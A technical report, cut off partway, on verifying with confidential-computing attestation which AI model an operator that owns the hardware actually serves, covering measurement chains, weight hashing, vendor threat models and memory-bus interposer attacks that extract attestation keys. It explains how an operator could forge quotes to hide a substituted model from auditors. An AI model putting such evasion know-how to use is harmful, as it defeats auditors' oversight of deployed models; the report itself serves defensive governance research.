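# Verifying an AI operator who physically owns the confidential computing hardware

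## What an attestation tells an auditor

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a processor run a program while keeping the program's data hidden from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and from whoever administers it. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded, and anyone with the manufacturer's public certificates can check the signature remotely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell these features to cloud customers who don't want to have to trust the cloud provider. A hospital can rent a server, confirm that it is running the hospital's own software, and only then send it patient records.

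People who work on AI governance want to use the signed statement to check what an AI company is running. A company might submit one model to an outside assessor and then serve its users another, perhaps a compressed copy that is cheaper to run or a copy without the safeguards. If the company's servers can prove which model they have loaded, the assessor can catch the substitution without visiting the server room. But unlike the cloud company in the hospital's case, which has little reason to take its own servers apart to cheat a hospital, the AI company is itself the party under suspicion, and it may own the chips, the racks and the building.

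In this report, the operator is the party that owns and runs the machines, and the auditor is the party that checks the operator's claims. The auditor could be a private assessor, a regulator or a treaty inspector. Illinois has already created work for private assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the state's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance.

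How thoroughly an auditor should check depends on how dishonest the operator might be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the second, auditors work for months and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company deploys, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The fourth, which is meant to be good enough for a treaty, drops that assumption and adds hardware attestation and destructive testing of sample hardware for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged this top level infeasible for the time being, and possibly ready by late 2027 if serious investment came soon. An attestation that catches an honest mix-up of model versions is useful at the second level even if a determined cheat could forge it, but the fourth level requires one that such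 a cheat could not forge.

### A server with eight GPUs

Suppose an auditor has evaluated a large language model and kept a hash of its weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 32 bytes, computed so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. The operator now serves the model to the public from an eight-GPU machine in its own datacenter. The auditor wants to confirm remotely that this machine uses those weights to answer users.

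Hardware of this size can already run in confidential mode, and the speed penalty is not a good enough reason for an operator to object to attestation. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a trial by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, on a platform built by the hosting company Tinfoil. The trial ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Confidential mode slowed ordinary serving by 6.7 percent. The slowdown rose to about 33 percent when research tools were copying out the model's internal activations, mostly because the tools send far more data over the encrypted link between processor and GPU.

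### From the factory to the quote

Before the operator buys a processor, its manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD, burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive an attestation key, the private key with which it signs statements about itself. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. That certificate is signed with a key that has its own certificate, and so on, forming a certificate chain that ends at a root key the manufacturer guards. If a signature checks out against the chain, it came from a key that the manufacturer certified.

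The operator installs the chip and switches the server on. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the usual boot sequence. A small program in read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware. The firmware sets up the memory and attached devices and loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. On a server that hosts virtual machines (software computers that share one physical machine), a program called the hypervisor then creates and manages them. The operator controls the hypervisor, which can normally read anything its virtual machines hold in memory.

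With confidential computing, the hypervisor next has the processor start a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor's working space that the hardware isolates from all other software. Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The processor creates a new encryption key for the machine and holds it in registers that no software can read. Main memory sits on separate modules connected to the processor by wires, and the processor encrypts everything the confidential virtual machine sends over them. The hypervisor still allocates the memory and can monitor which addresses are in use, but it can see the contents only as ciphertext.

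While the virtual machine loads, the hardware records what is loading. It hashes the initial contents and stores the result in a protected register. Each stage of the startup then hashes the next one before handing over control, and folds that hash into a register according to a fixed rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final register values are the measurement. Software inside the machine can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choosing. If the operator loads a doctored kernel, the value changes, and nothing that loads afterwards can change it back.

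Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe this as a cascade of stages in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force document from which the field takes much of its vocabulary. The bottom stage has nothing underneath it to measure it, so claims about it normally come from an outside party, in a statement called an endorsement. For a processor, the natural endorser is the manufacturer.

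Each of the eight GPUs has its own memory, firmware and keys, and can sign a statement about itself. The confidential virtual machine can collect these statements and send them with its own. Birkholz and colleagues call such a system a composite device, and hold that a verifier has to appraise every part before trusting the whole.

At this point the auditor can put its question. It sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The processor answers with a quote, which in simplified form is

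Q = Sign(M ‖ n ‖ p)

where M is the measurement, n the nonce, and p a public key that the virtual machine generated for itself at startup. The signature comes from the attestation key. The nonce stops the operator from replaying a quote that it saved last month, when the right software was running. The key p lets the auditor, or a user, open an encrypted connection that ends inside this particular virtual machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain why p belongs in the signed statement: without it, the connection leads only to some machine that is able to present a valid quote.

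*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces the auditor's work to three checks. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement must match a reference value the auditor trusts, and the nonce must be the one the auditor just sent. Trask and colleagues add a fourth check, for a minimum firmware version. The processor ties its firmware version to the key that signs the quote, so an auditor can reject any machine whose firmware has known vulnerabilities.

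The reference value is a hash, which is useful to the auditor only if they know which source code produces it. The clean way to establish this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source gets a bit-for-bit identical file and therefore the same hash. The processor's own firmware is closed, so the auditor has to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

### Getting the weights into the measurement

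So far the measurement covers an operating system and a program that can run models, but not the weights, which the auditor cares about. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the weights load from disk after boot, so the processor does not measure them.

The solution is to measure code that rejects the wrong weights, together with the hash it checks them against. Tinfoil (2026) describes its own version in detail. A tool splits the disk image that holds the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single 32-byte root hash remains. (This structure is called a Merkle tree.) The operator puts the root hash on the kernel's command line, the short string of settings that the kernel receives when it starts. The hardware measures the command line along with the kernel, so the root hash becomes part of M before the machine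 reads any weights. After that, whenever the inference program reads a block from the disk, a Linux kernel component called dm-verity hashes the block and uses the tree to check it against the root hash. If even one bit of the block has changed, the program gets an error instead of the data.

The hash tree scales well. A 4-kilobyte block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so each level of the tree is 128 times smaller than the one below it, and four levels cover a file of about 1.1 terabytes. The tree adds roughly one part in 127 to the storage, which agrees with the 0.8 percent Tinfoil measured. Building the image for Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading takes around 80 percent longer with the checks on, but this delay occurs only when the server starts.

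The method also works for secret weights, because an auditor who computed the root hash during the evaluation can later recognize it in the measurement without holding a copy of the model. Both sides must hash the same thing in the same way. If the operator serves a version stored at lower numerical precision, the root hash will not match the one from the audit, however similarly the two versions behave. It is worse if different models produce the same hash. Gloria Z warns that a loosely specified hashing scheme can allow this even for models with significantly different properties, without anyone breaking the hash function. A feature flag or environment variable outside the weights file can also change what the inference program does. If the measurement leaves it out, the operator can alter it without the change showing in the quote.

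The auditor compares the measurement in the quote with one it has computed itself from the published software and the root hash on file. If they match and the other checks pass, the auditor has good evidence that some machine with a certified key started software that rejects any weights that don't match that root hash. The check on disk reads ends once the weights are in GPU memory, and the quote doesn't describe what the GPUs are holding an hour later.

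### Two audits that used the technique, and what they assumed

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the first of these designs, is built around benchmarks. The auditor encrypts its test questions and code, the model's owner encrypts the weights, and both send their files to a TEE. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When the model later serves the public, a second TEE hashes the weights and aborts if they differ from those in the record. Each user can then get a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer and the audited model, which goes further than an occasional quote sent to an auditor. The small prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on CPUs in Amazon's cloud, at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The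 eight-GPU trial with GLM-5.1 has since dealt with the worry about scale.

Schnabl and colleagues are optimistic about physical access. Their threat model includes attackers who can take snapshots of memory, and they argue that memory encryption keeps the data secret from these attackers. But secrecy is not the main concern in the running example, because the operator already has the weights. The auditor needs assurance that the operator cannot change what runs or sign a false quote. The encryption argument does not address this, and the prototype does not test it. Amazon supplied both the trusted hardware and the building that housed it, so neither the model's owner nor the auditor ever had physical access to the machine.

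The second case comes closer to the running example, because the company under evaluation owned both the model and the datacenter, although the purpose was to protect the evaluators' prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested a Google model on Google's own cloud without Google seeing the questions. According to the technical account by Trask and colleagues, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single Nvidia H100 inside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor. Trask and colleagues state their central assumption that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. They also claim that a provider who physically inspected the memory would learn nothing, because the keys sit in hardware that no software can read. That reason only addresses access through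 software, and an owner can also use physical tools on the hardware.

They acknowledge other gaps. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the guest operating system. Some of the inference code also stayed proprietary and uninspected, which the research institute AVERI, one of the evaluators, knew and accepted. This arrangement seems reasonable for keeping a benchmark out of future training data, but it would be a poor one for an auditor who suspected Google of serving a different model.

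Designs from general cloud computing tend to state more openly that they trust whoever controls the hardware. *C8s* (2026), an architecture for running clusters of confidential machines, treats the cloud company's hypervisor as hostile but trusts the company, which racks and cables the servers, not to attack the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also assumes that the provider's physical infrastructure is trustworthy. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, relies on the service provider to guarantee that the signing key at the root of the system has not leaked. These assumptions are sensible when a third party runs the datacenter, but in the running example the auditor would be relying on a guarantee from the company it is investigating. Chip manufacturers exclude most physical attacks from what they promise, and the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential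 Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

### The auditor's inference in six premises

Even when a quote passes every check, an auditor needs six further premises to conclude that users' answers come from the weights the auditor evaluated. The checks establish none of these premises.

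1. The signing key exists only inside a genuine chip. The signature shows that someone used a certified key. If the operator has extracted that key, it can sign any measurement it likes on any computer, and the auditor will see a flawless quote for software that never ran.

2. The measurement is true and stays true. The registers must have recorded what really loaded, and the software must still be in memory, unaltered, when users send their questions. A quote describes the startup, and a server may run for months after it.

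3. The GPUs that do the work are the GPUs that attested. The processor checks the weights as they come off the disk, but the GPUs hold them and do nearly all of the arithmetic. The auditor therefore needs all eight to be genuine, in confidential mode, and attached to this virtual machine and no other.

4. Users' answers come from that machine. An honest server can sit in a rack and produce perfect quotes while the public's traffic goes to the one beside it. Gloria Z makes a related point about a single machine, whose hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model, since neither can see the other. A user's connection can be tied to a quote by means of the key p, but the service has to offer this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, Google's Vertex AI does not expose it for inference with Gemini or its partners'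 models.

5. Someone other than the operator can vouch that nobody has opened the machine. The quote has no field for this. It identifies a key and a software state, and both can look the same whether the server stands in a locked cage or lies in pieces on the operator's workbench. Since physical access is how an owner would set about breaking several of the other premises, the auditor needs some evidence about custody, and it has to come from outside the chip.

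6. The manufacturer has certified no false keys. A company that can certify attestation keys can certify one that lives on an ordinary laptop, and quotes signed with it would pass. Gloria Z considers the origin of these keys the hardest part of the hardware to accept. A private assessor in a domestic audit may be content to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia on the point. A treaty inspector, whose counterpart may be the government of the country where the manufacturer has its headquarters, has more reason to hesitate.

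## The operator as the adversary

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they can do, and which of their attacks the system should withstand. The makers of confidential computing wrote theirs for a cloud customer who rents a machine in someone else's building. Several of the auditor's six premises depend on hardware that resists attacks by its owner, so the auditor needs to know what protection the makers promise against owners. These promises vary between documents, sometimes within the same company.

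### What the makers promise

The broadest promise of protection comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's trade body and a Linux Foundation project whose members include Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Its paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) counts the infrastructure's owner, and anyone else with physical access to the hardware, among the parties that a TEE should keep out, which would include the operator in the running example.

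The Consortium partly retracts this when it lists specific attacks. It expects protection against "basic" physical attacks. These include removing chilled memory modules to read them elsewhere (a cold-boot attack), monitoring the bus (the wires that carry data between components), and plugging a malicious device into a port. It excludes attacks that need long-term or invasive access, such as scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope. The Consortium wants attacking a TEE not to be "economically or logically viable" for the machine's owner, but concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently.

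In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) assumes that the hypervisor, the host's firmware and every attached device are malicious and may be working together. The two earlier versions of the technology assumed a hypervisor that was benign but might have bugs. The new assumption covers nearly everything an owner could do through software, but AMD claims much less protection against physical attacks. It says SEV-SNP can block cold-boot attacks, but it puts tampering with the memory bus of a running machine out of scope, on the grounds that such attacks are very complex and require considerable local access and resources.

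The exclusion follows from how SEV-SNP protects memory. The processor keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and checks it before letting any software write to the page. This stops a hostile hypervisor, whose writes all go through the processor, but not a circuit board on the wires between the processor and the memory modules, which can change the signals on those wires without going through the processor.

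Security researchers call such a board an interposer. In autumn 2025 two groups disclosed three interposer attacks: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD servers. The company's public response, *TEE.fail* (Intel, 2025), stated that the research did not change Intel's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. On the same day, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced that AMD planned no mitigations and referred readers to the threat table in the 2020 white paper.

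That table is narrower than AMD's reply suggests. It has two rows for physical attacks, one for analyzing memory offline and one for corrupting it while the machine runs. TEE.fail did neither, since its interposer only read the traffic on a live bus. AMD's reply puts physical attacks in general out of scope, although the white paper lists cold-boot attacks among those the technology can block. AMD gave much the same answer to a group of European researchers who reported that an attacker with physical access to the motherboard could compromise the secrecy and integrity of a protected machine. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD also declined to release a fix and pointed to the table.

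*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) sets the goal that interposers on buses such as PCIe, which links the processor to the GPU, and DDR, which links the processor to its main memory, should not be able to leak data or code. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) repeats that goal. Both Nvidia white papers put basic physical attacks in scope and sophisticated ones out of scope, but neither defines the boundary between them.

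Nvidia has good grounds for the goal on the PCIe link. The GPU encrypts what it sends and attaches a tag that reveals any change to the message, and both ends count messages so that the receiver will reject replayed ones. But main memory belongs to the CPU, and Nertney and Mandakolathur leave its protection to the CPU vendors, Intel and AMD, which exclude memory interposers from their own guarantees. An auditor who relied on the white paper would therefore be counting on a protection that neither company offers. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, in its deployment guide, lists physical attack without qualification among the things that the system does not protect against.

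Nvidia is less careful in its promotional material. A page about training on H100 GPUs advertises "proof of regulatory compliance" and protection against access or modification by the platform provider. The customer in this case is a hospital or bank that must show its regulator that it kept its data safe on rented machines. Without that context, a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the hardware can prove its owner's compliance. Another Nvidia post names physical attacks among the remaining risks to virtual machines, then presents confidential computing as the solution for data in use. An Nvidia slide deck, *Confidential Computing*, lists protection from "machine owners" as a benefit.

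AMD and the Linux developers have done the same. In a 2021 presentation for AMD, Singh recommended SEV-SNP for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted", but on the next slide promised to prevent only offline physical attacks. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, TDX protects virtual machines from "the host and physical attacks", which is much more than Intel now claims. A regulator who based an audit regime on these statements would be misled, because the vendors' threat models exclude the attacks an owner is best placed to carry out.

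### What changes when the owner is the suspect

A cloud customer, or tenant, can enforce its terms by withholding its secrets until the machine passes attestation, as the hospital does with its patient records. In the usual arrangement, which Nvidia's deployment guide describes, the model's owner ships the weights encrypted, and a separate authority releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation matches an approved configuration. The customer then sends its data to that machine. A machine that fails the check gets neither the decrypted weights nor the data, so whoever controls it can't steal them.

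The auditor has no such hold over the operator. The operator trained the model and has the unencrypted weights, so it can run them on any machine, attested or not. Putting an encrypted copy behind a key would not restrict it. Nvidia's guide assigns the model, the hosting platform, the application and the release of keys to different parties, each of which limits what the others can do. In the running example, one company fills all of these roles unless the auditor insists on running the key service. Even then, the auditor would only be guarding a copy of weights that the operator already has. The auditor can withhold only its approval. That may matter a great deal if the law requires approval, but the operator can keep running the model in the meantime.

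An auditor also needs the hardware to keep fewer secrets than a tenant does. A tenant wants everything in the machine's memory protected, while an auditor who wants to know which model is running needs only the attestation key to stay secret. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, on the blog Unmitigated Risk, describes an attack called TDXRay that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a TDX virtual machine by observing which parts of the processor's cache the model's software touched. That would be a serious breach for a tenant such as a hospital, but it matters very little to the auditor, and the operator of an AI service can often read its users' prompts anyway.

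Forging quotes is easier than stealing a particular tenant's data, which requires attacking the server that holds the data while it is there. A forger needs a certified key, and a key from any genuine chip of the right model will do unless the auditor keeps a list of which chips should be producing quotes. The operator can therefore buy an extra processor and work on it in a workshop for as long as necessary, away from the machines that serve the public.

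An operator who owns the hardware can ruin any number of chips in private and needs to succeed only once. The physical attacker usually imagined in a cloud datacenter is a rogue technician with a few minutes alone at a rack, who has to get past colleagues and cameras, cannot practice on the target, and may get only one attempt. Suppose that an attempt on a spare chip succeeds one time in ten, and that the attempts are independent. With twenty spares, the owner's chance of extracting at least one key is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A defense that relies on attacks being slow and unreliable is therefore much weaker against an owner. The Consortium's threat model excludes long-term access, which an owner has from the day the hardware arrives.

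The owner can also combine physical tools with software. The attack that European researchers reported to AMD required both physical access to the motherboard and privileged access to the host's software. An outsider would have to obtain each separately, and a datacenter can assign different people to handle the hardware and to administer it. But the operator employs both groups and can ask them to cooperate. ANSSI distinguishes between fellow tenants, hostile administrators, people with physical access, and manufacturers or others in the supply chain. The operator of the eight-GPU server is an administrator and also has physical access.

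The operator also writes, or at least chooses, the software inside the confidential virtual machine. AMD's threat model treats the virtual machine as fully trusted and responsible for its own defenses, which is reasonable when the machine belongs to the person who wants protection. Nvidia's guide likewise excludes protection against a malicious software image from the model provider or weaknesses in the inference code. A tenant has no reason to sabotage its own software, but the operator might well have one. A service with a deliberate weakness would load and produce an accurate measurement, then let the operator interfere from outside. A reproducible build lets the auditor look for such a weakness in the published source, but whether the auditor finds it depends on how good the review is.

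The operator also controls the power and the network. Vendors generally exclude denial of service from their threat models, reasonably, because no chip can stop somebody from unplugging it. A tenant inconvenienced by an outage can change suppliers, but an auditor is left with a gap in the evidence. If the server is down for maintenance whenever an awkward request arrives, no cryptographic check fails, but the auditor doesn't learn what users were getting that day. The hardware cannot distinguish a genuine outage from one staged to avoid scrutiny, so an audit agreement has to state in advance how many missing attestation quotes count as a failure.

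### Whether the exclusion is reasonable

The vendors can make a respectable case. Datacenters already have physical security, such as the restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks that Nertney and Mandakolathur mention. A cloud company that took its own servers apart to spy on a customer would risk its entire business for one customer's data, and dozens of employees might find out. Cloud customers mostly face hypervisor bugs, malicious neighbors and administrators who misuse their privileges, and confidential computing makes all of these less dangerous. ANSSI, which is as critical of the technology as any government agency, still advises cloud users to turn it on as an extra layer of defense.

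Protection against physical attacks can also reduce a chip's performance. According to ANSSI, Intel's first TEE technology, SGX, protected the integrity of its memory, but a later version dropped this protection to improve performance and make memory use more flexible. A customer with a large workload and a trustworthy host might well prefer the faster chip. AMD can also fairly say that it told its customers, since it published the exclusion in January 2020, more than five years before TEE.fail.

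Critics say this defense gives up the main selling point of TEEs. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, grants that the recent attacks need physical access but replies that enclaves, another name for TEEs, are supposed to guard against exactly that. The blog Unmitigated Risk makes the same complaint about the cloud, where a provider has physical access to every server it operates, so a guarantee that excludes physical access does not cover the provider. The blog also puts the cost of the TEE.fail device at about $1,000, a tiny fraction of the price of an eight-GPU server. AMD originally justified the exclusion by saying that bus attacks were complex and required significant resources. That reason is weaker now, and AMD's October 2025 reply does not repeat it, relying only on the published scope.

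In *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) accept that today's deployments rely on a trusted cloud provider to keep the hardware safe, but point out that a remote user cannot tell from the attestation who that provider is. Most of them work at Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They would like vendors to bring physical attacks into the threat model, but consider this less likely because it would take new TEE designs. Their more modest proposal is to tie each attestation to a known provider. That would reassure someone who trusts Google or Microsoft, but in the running example the provider is the suspect.

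Cryptocurrency networks are probably the closest parallel to the auditor's problem. Some let anybody join with their own TEE, and the people who run the machines may gain from cheating. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, summarizes Intel's and AMD's refusals to cover bus attacks and adds that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way to patch a processor already in use. Such a network cannot assume that a trustworthy datacenter will protect the hardware, because it doesn't know whose hardware it is using.

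For a hospital renting a server, the exclusion seems defensible, provided that the vendors are honest about it in their sales material. For the auditor, the vendors' main argument is circular, because the datacenter that supplies the physical security belongs to the operator. ANSSI advises anyone who fears a hostile provider to switch to one they trust, or to run dedicated hardware in a controlled environment. The auditor can't follow this advice, because moving the model to the auditor's own servers would establish what those servers run, but not what the public is getting from the operator's. Still, the vendors' argument shows that the auditor needs physical security that somebody other than the operator provides or at least checks.

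### Three kinds of operator

How much of this matters depends on the operator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. Nearly every owner of a large AI datacenter is a company or a state, so it makes more sense for the auditor to divide the companies by motive.

The first case is a company that has passed its evaluation and wants to save money by serving a compressed copy of the model during busy hours. Its engineers fully control the servers' software, but nobody on the staff has ever attacked a chip. Such a company tends to cheat in ways that it can later explain as a mistake, such as a wrong version number or a misconfigured load balancer. Attestation with ordinary hardware works well here. The substitution would change the measurement, so the company would have to forge a quote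 to hide it, and it could not explain an interposer attached to a server as a mistake. Any firm in this business can afford the $1,000 of equipment, but a manager would have to order a fraud, and several employees would have to carry it out, for the sake of a lower hardware bill.

A company that is hiding a violation from a regulator has more at stake. It may have removed a safeguard that the assessor tested or deployed a new model without declaring it, and discovery could mean a heavy fine or the loss of its license to operate. It can afford to hire hardware security specialists and buy processors for them to destroy in testing. It knows what the auditor checks and roughly when, and a yearly audit like the one Illinois requires gives it months to prepare. The vendors' exclusions matter most for this operator, since the published attacks are well within its means and it has a motive to use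 them.

A developer's weakness as an adversary is that it is still subject to a government's laws. A court can order it to hand over records, employees can report it, and an inspector with a warrant can enter the building. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) observes that a domestic regulator may be able to rely on trusted intermediaries, such as cloud providers, to verify how a company uses its chips. A developer that owns its datacenter has no cloud provider to fill this role, perhaps for reasons unrelated to cheating. It will usually still be a covert adversary, meaning one that cheats only if it expects not to be caught, so a modest chance of discovery may be enough to deter it.

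The hardest case is a state that has promised in a treaty to limit what its AI companies run. Its motive may be military advantage, which makes the Consortium's test of economic viability almost irrelevant. It can have a national laboratory work on the invasive attacks that every vendor excludes from its threat model. It can order the datacenter's owner and staff to cooperate and make it a crime to tell the inspectors. It may also be able to coerce the chips' manufacturer or one of its suppliers, if either is within reach. ANSSI puts attackers with this sort of power in the same category as the manufacturer, which confidential computing does not claim to resist. Petrie and Aarne note that rival states may have no intermediary whom both would allow to look deeply into their AI programs.

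Ansari judges that today's commercial attestation still falls substantially short of what would withstand a state with physical access, though the gap is narrowing. The paper's assessment of TEEs for governance rests partly on the belief that Nvidia's confidential mode cannot span several GPUs. The trial with GLM-5.1 on eight of them has since shown that it can, but the problem of physical access remains. Ansari proposes a lower target for treaty hardware, which should make tampering evident but need not make it impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material.

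That standard is appropriate for a state that wants to keep the treaty's benefits while secretly breaking it. A state that has decided to leave the treaty can switch off the attestation service and send the inspectors home. Its rivals will know at once that something has changed, though they may not know what the state is running.

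## Whether the attestation key stays secret

The auditor's first assumption is that the signing key exists only inside a genuine chip. TEE.fail, one of the 2025 interposer attacks, disproved that assumption for current Intel servers. How much an operator gains from a stolen key depends on where the key sits in the chain of certificates behind a quote.

### The chain behind an Intel quote

Each Intel server has a provisioning certification key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run TDX servers, describes the procedure. When the server first boots, its firmware prepares a file about the machine's CPUs. The file includes keys that the CPUs have established with one another, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can decrypt them. The operator sends the file to that service, which checks that the CPUs are genuine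 and issues the PCK certificate.

The PCK does not sign quotes. It certifies attestation keys, and those sign the quotes. Intel designed this arrangement for SGX, its older technology, and TDX reuses it, so both kinds of signing happen in SGX enclaves, which are small protected programs on the same server as the confidential virtual machine. The provisioning certification enclave uses the PCK, and the quoting enclave uses the attestation key. When the auditor asks for a quote, the processor writes a report that contains the virtual machine's measurement. The quoting enclave confirms that the report comes from its own server and signs it. From the top down, the chain is

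Intel's root key → PCK → attestation key → quote

where each arrow stands for a signature. (In practice Intel has an intermediate key between its root and the PCK.)

An operator that steals an attestation key can sign any measurement until somebody replaces the key. A stolen PCK is worse because its holder can generate and certify new attestation keys on a laptop, and replacing the server's own attestation key would not stop this. Someone who stole Intel's root key could certify servers that never existed, but Intel is responsible for guarding that key and the operator never has it.

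In the running example, the operator could take the PCK from one server and then serve the public a compressed model from machines with confidential mode switched off. It would answer each of the auditor's nonces with a quote for the approved software, and the quote would pass every check, including the one for firmware version if the PCK came from an up-to-date machine.

The theft of one key also casts doubt on servers that nobody has opened. The thief could have forged any quote that an auditor accepts on its signature alone, including quotes that appear to come from a different company's datacenter.

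An auditor can limit the damage from a stolen key by also checking which processor the certificate names. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out that the PCK certificate contains an identifier unique to the processor, so a forged quote still identifies the machine the key came from. If an operator used one stolen key to answer for a thousand servers, the same identifier would appear for all of them. An auditor who records the identifiers, or compares them with a list of accepted machines, would notice. The operator would then need a key from every machine it wanted to impersonate, which would take a lot of work, although it could use the same equipment each time.

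### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

On Intel servers, the enclaves that use these keys hold them in main memory, so keeping them secret from an interposer depends on how good the memory encryption is. *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) describes this encryption, which uses AES-XTS, a standard method that many products also use to encrypt disks.

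AES turns a 16-byte block into another 16-byte block under a secret key. If the processor used AES alone, every block of zeros in memory would have the same ciphertext, and an observer could see at a glance which parts of memory were blank. XTS prevents this by mixing in the address. In simplified form, the processor computes

T = E(K₂, a)

C = E(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where P is the data, a its physical address, E the AES cipher, K₁ and K₂ two secret keys, and C the ciphertext that travels to the memory module. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Cryptographers call T the tweak. Two blocks of zeros at different addresses have different tweaks, and therefore different ciphertexts.

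But nothing in the formula changes over time. Suppose a program writes zeros to one address, then ones, then zeros again. If the first ciphertext begins 8f3a and the second 41c7, the third must begin 8f3a, because the data, address and keys are the same as in the first write. An observer who can't decrypt anything still learns that the first and third writes were equal and the second was different. If the observer also knows from the source code that this address starts out as zeros, they can tell whenever it returns to zero.

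Encryption with this property is deterministic. Intel's paper calls it a codebook, because an observer who watches one address for long enough can compile a dictionary that translates ciphertexts into contents. Each 16-byte block of memory has its own dictionary. The method works on blocks that take only a few values, but not on a block of random data, which can take 2¹²⁸ values and will practically never repeat.

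Cryptographic programmers already guard against a related leak by writing constant-time code, which executes the same instructions and visits the same addresses in the same order whatever the key is. Neither the running time nor a record of the addresses then reveals anything about the key, but the data that the code writes can still depend on it. For example, a routine might work through a key one bit at a time and at each step write one of two possible blocks to the same address. The routine takes equally long for every key, but the ciphertext at that address switches between two forms according to the key's bits. An observer who works out which form means 0 can read the key from the sequence.

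Intel acknowledges the weakness. A table in its paper rates TDX and SGX as only partially protecting the confidentiality of memory against physical attack, because AES-XTS protects against an attacker who sees each ciphertext once, as in a cold-boot attack, but not against one who watches the ciphertext change.

SGX on desktop and laptop processors did not have this problem. Its tweak changed with every write, as Sakurai notes, so writing zeros twice produced two unrelated ciphertexts. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) reports that the processor also kept a tree of version numbers for the protected data. This design could protect only a small amount of memory. At the time of the paper, the largest protected region on any Intel chip was 128 megabytes, of which programs could use 93.5. The weights of Kimi K2 take up 554 gigabytes,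 nearly 6,000 times that usable amount. Intel moved to the simpler encryption for its server chips, which raised the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to the researchers who later broke that encryption.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

Lee and colleagues described an attack at a security conference in 2020 in which they put an interposer between the processor and the memory of an Intel machine with SGX and recorded the addresses that the processor requested, which travel unencrypted. They recovered most of the sensitive data in two applications, a spell-checker and a program that caches data for websites, from the pattern of addresses. They did not recover an attestation key. The contents of memory would not have helped them much, because the machine used the older SGX, which encrypts memory with the changing tweak.

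Even in 2020, a company with an eight-GPU server could have afforded to rent a signal analyzer for a month. Lee and colleagues' survey of vendors lists two for rent, at $6,500 and $8,000 a month. Later work quoted $170,000 as the cost of an attack, which could suggest that such attacks were impractical, but that was the price of the most capable analyzer in the survey.

WireTap followed in September 2025. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built an interposer for under $1,000, used it to read ciphertext from a server whose encryption is deterministic, and obtained an SGX attestation key. Intel described the method as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4, an older type of memory. An auditor could reasonably have responded by insisting on newer servers with DDR5, which is faster and harder to tap.

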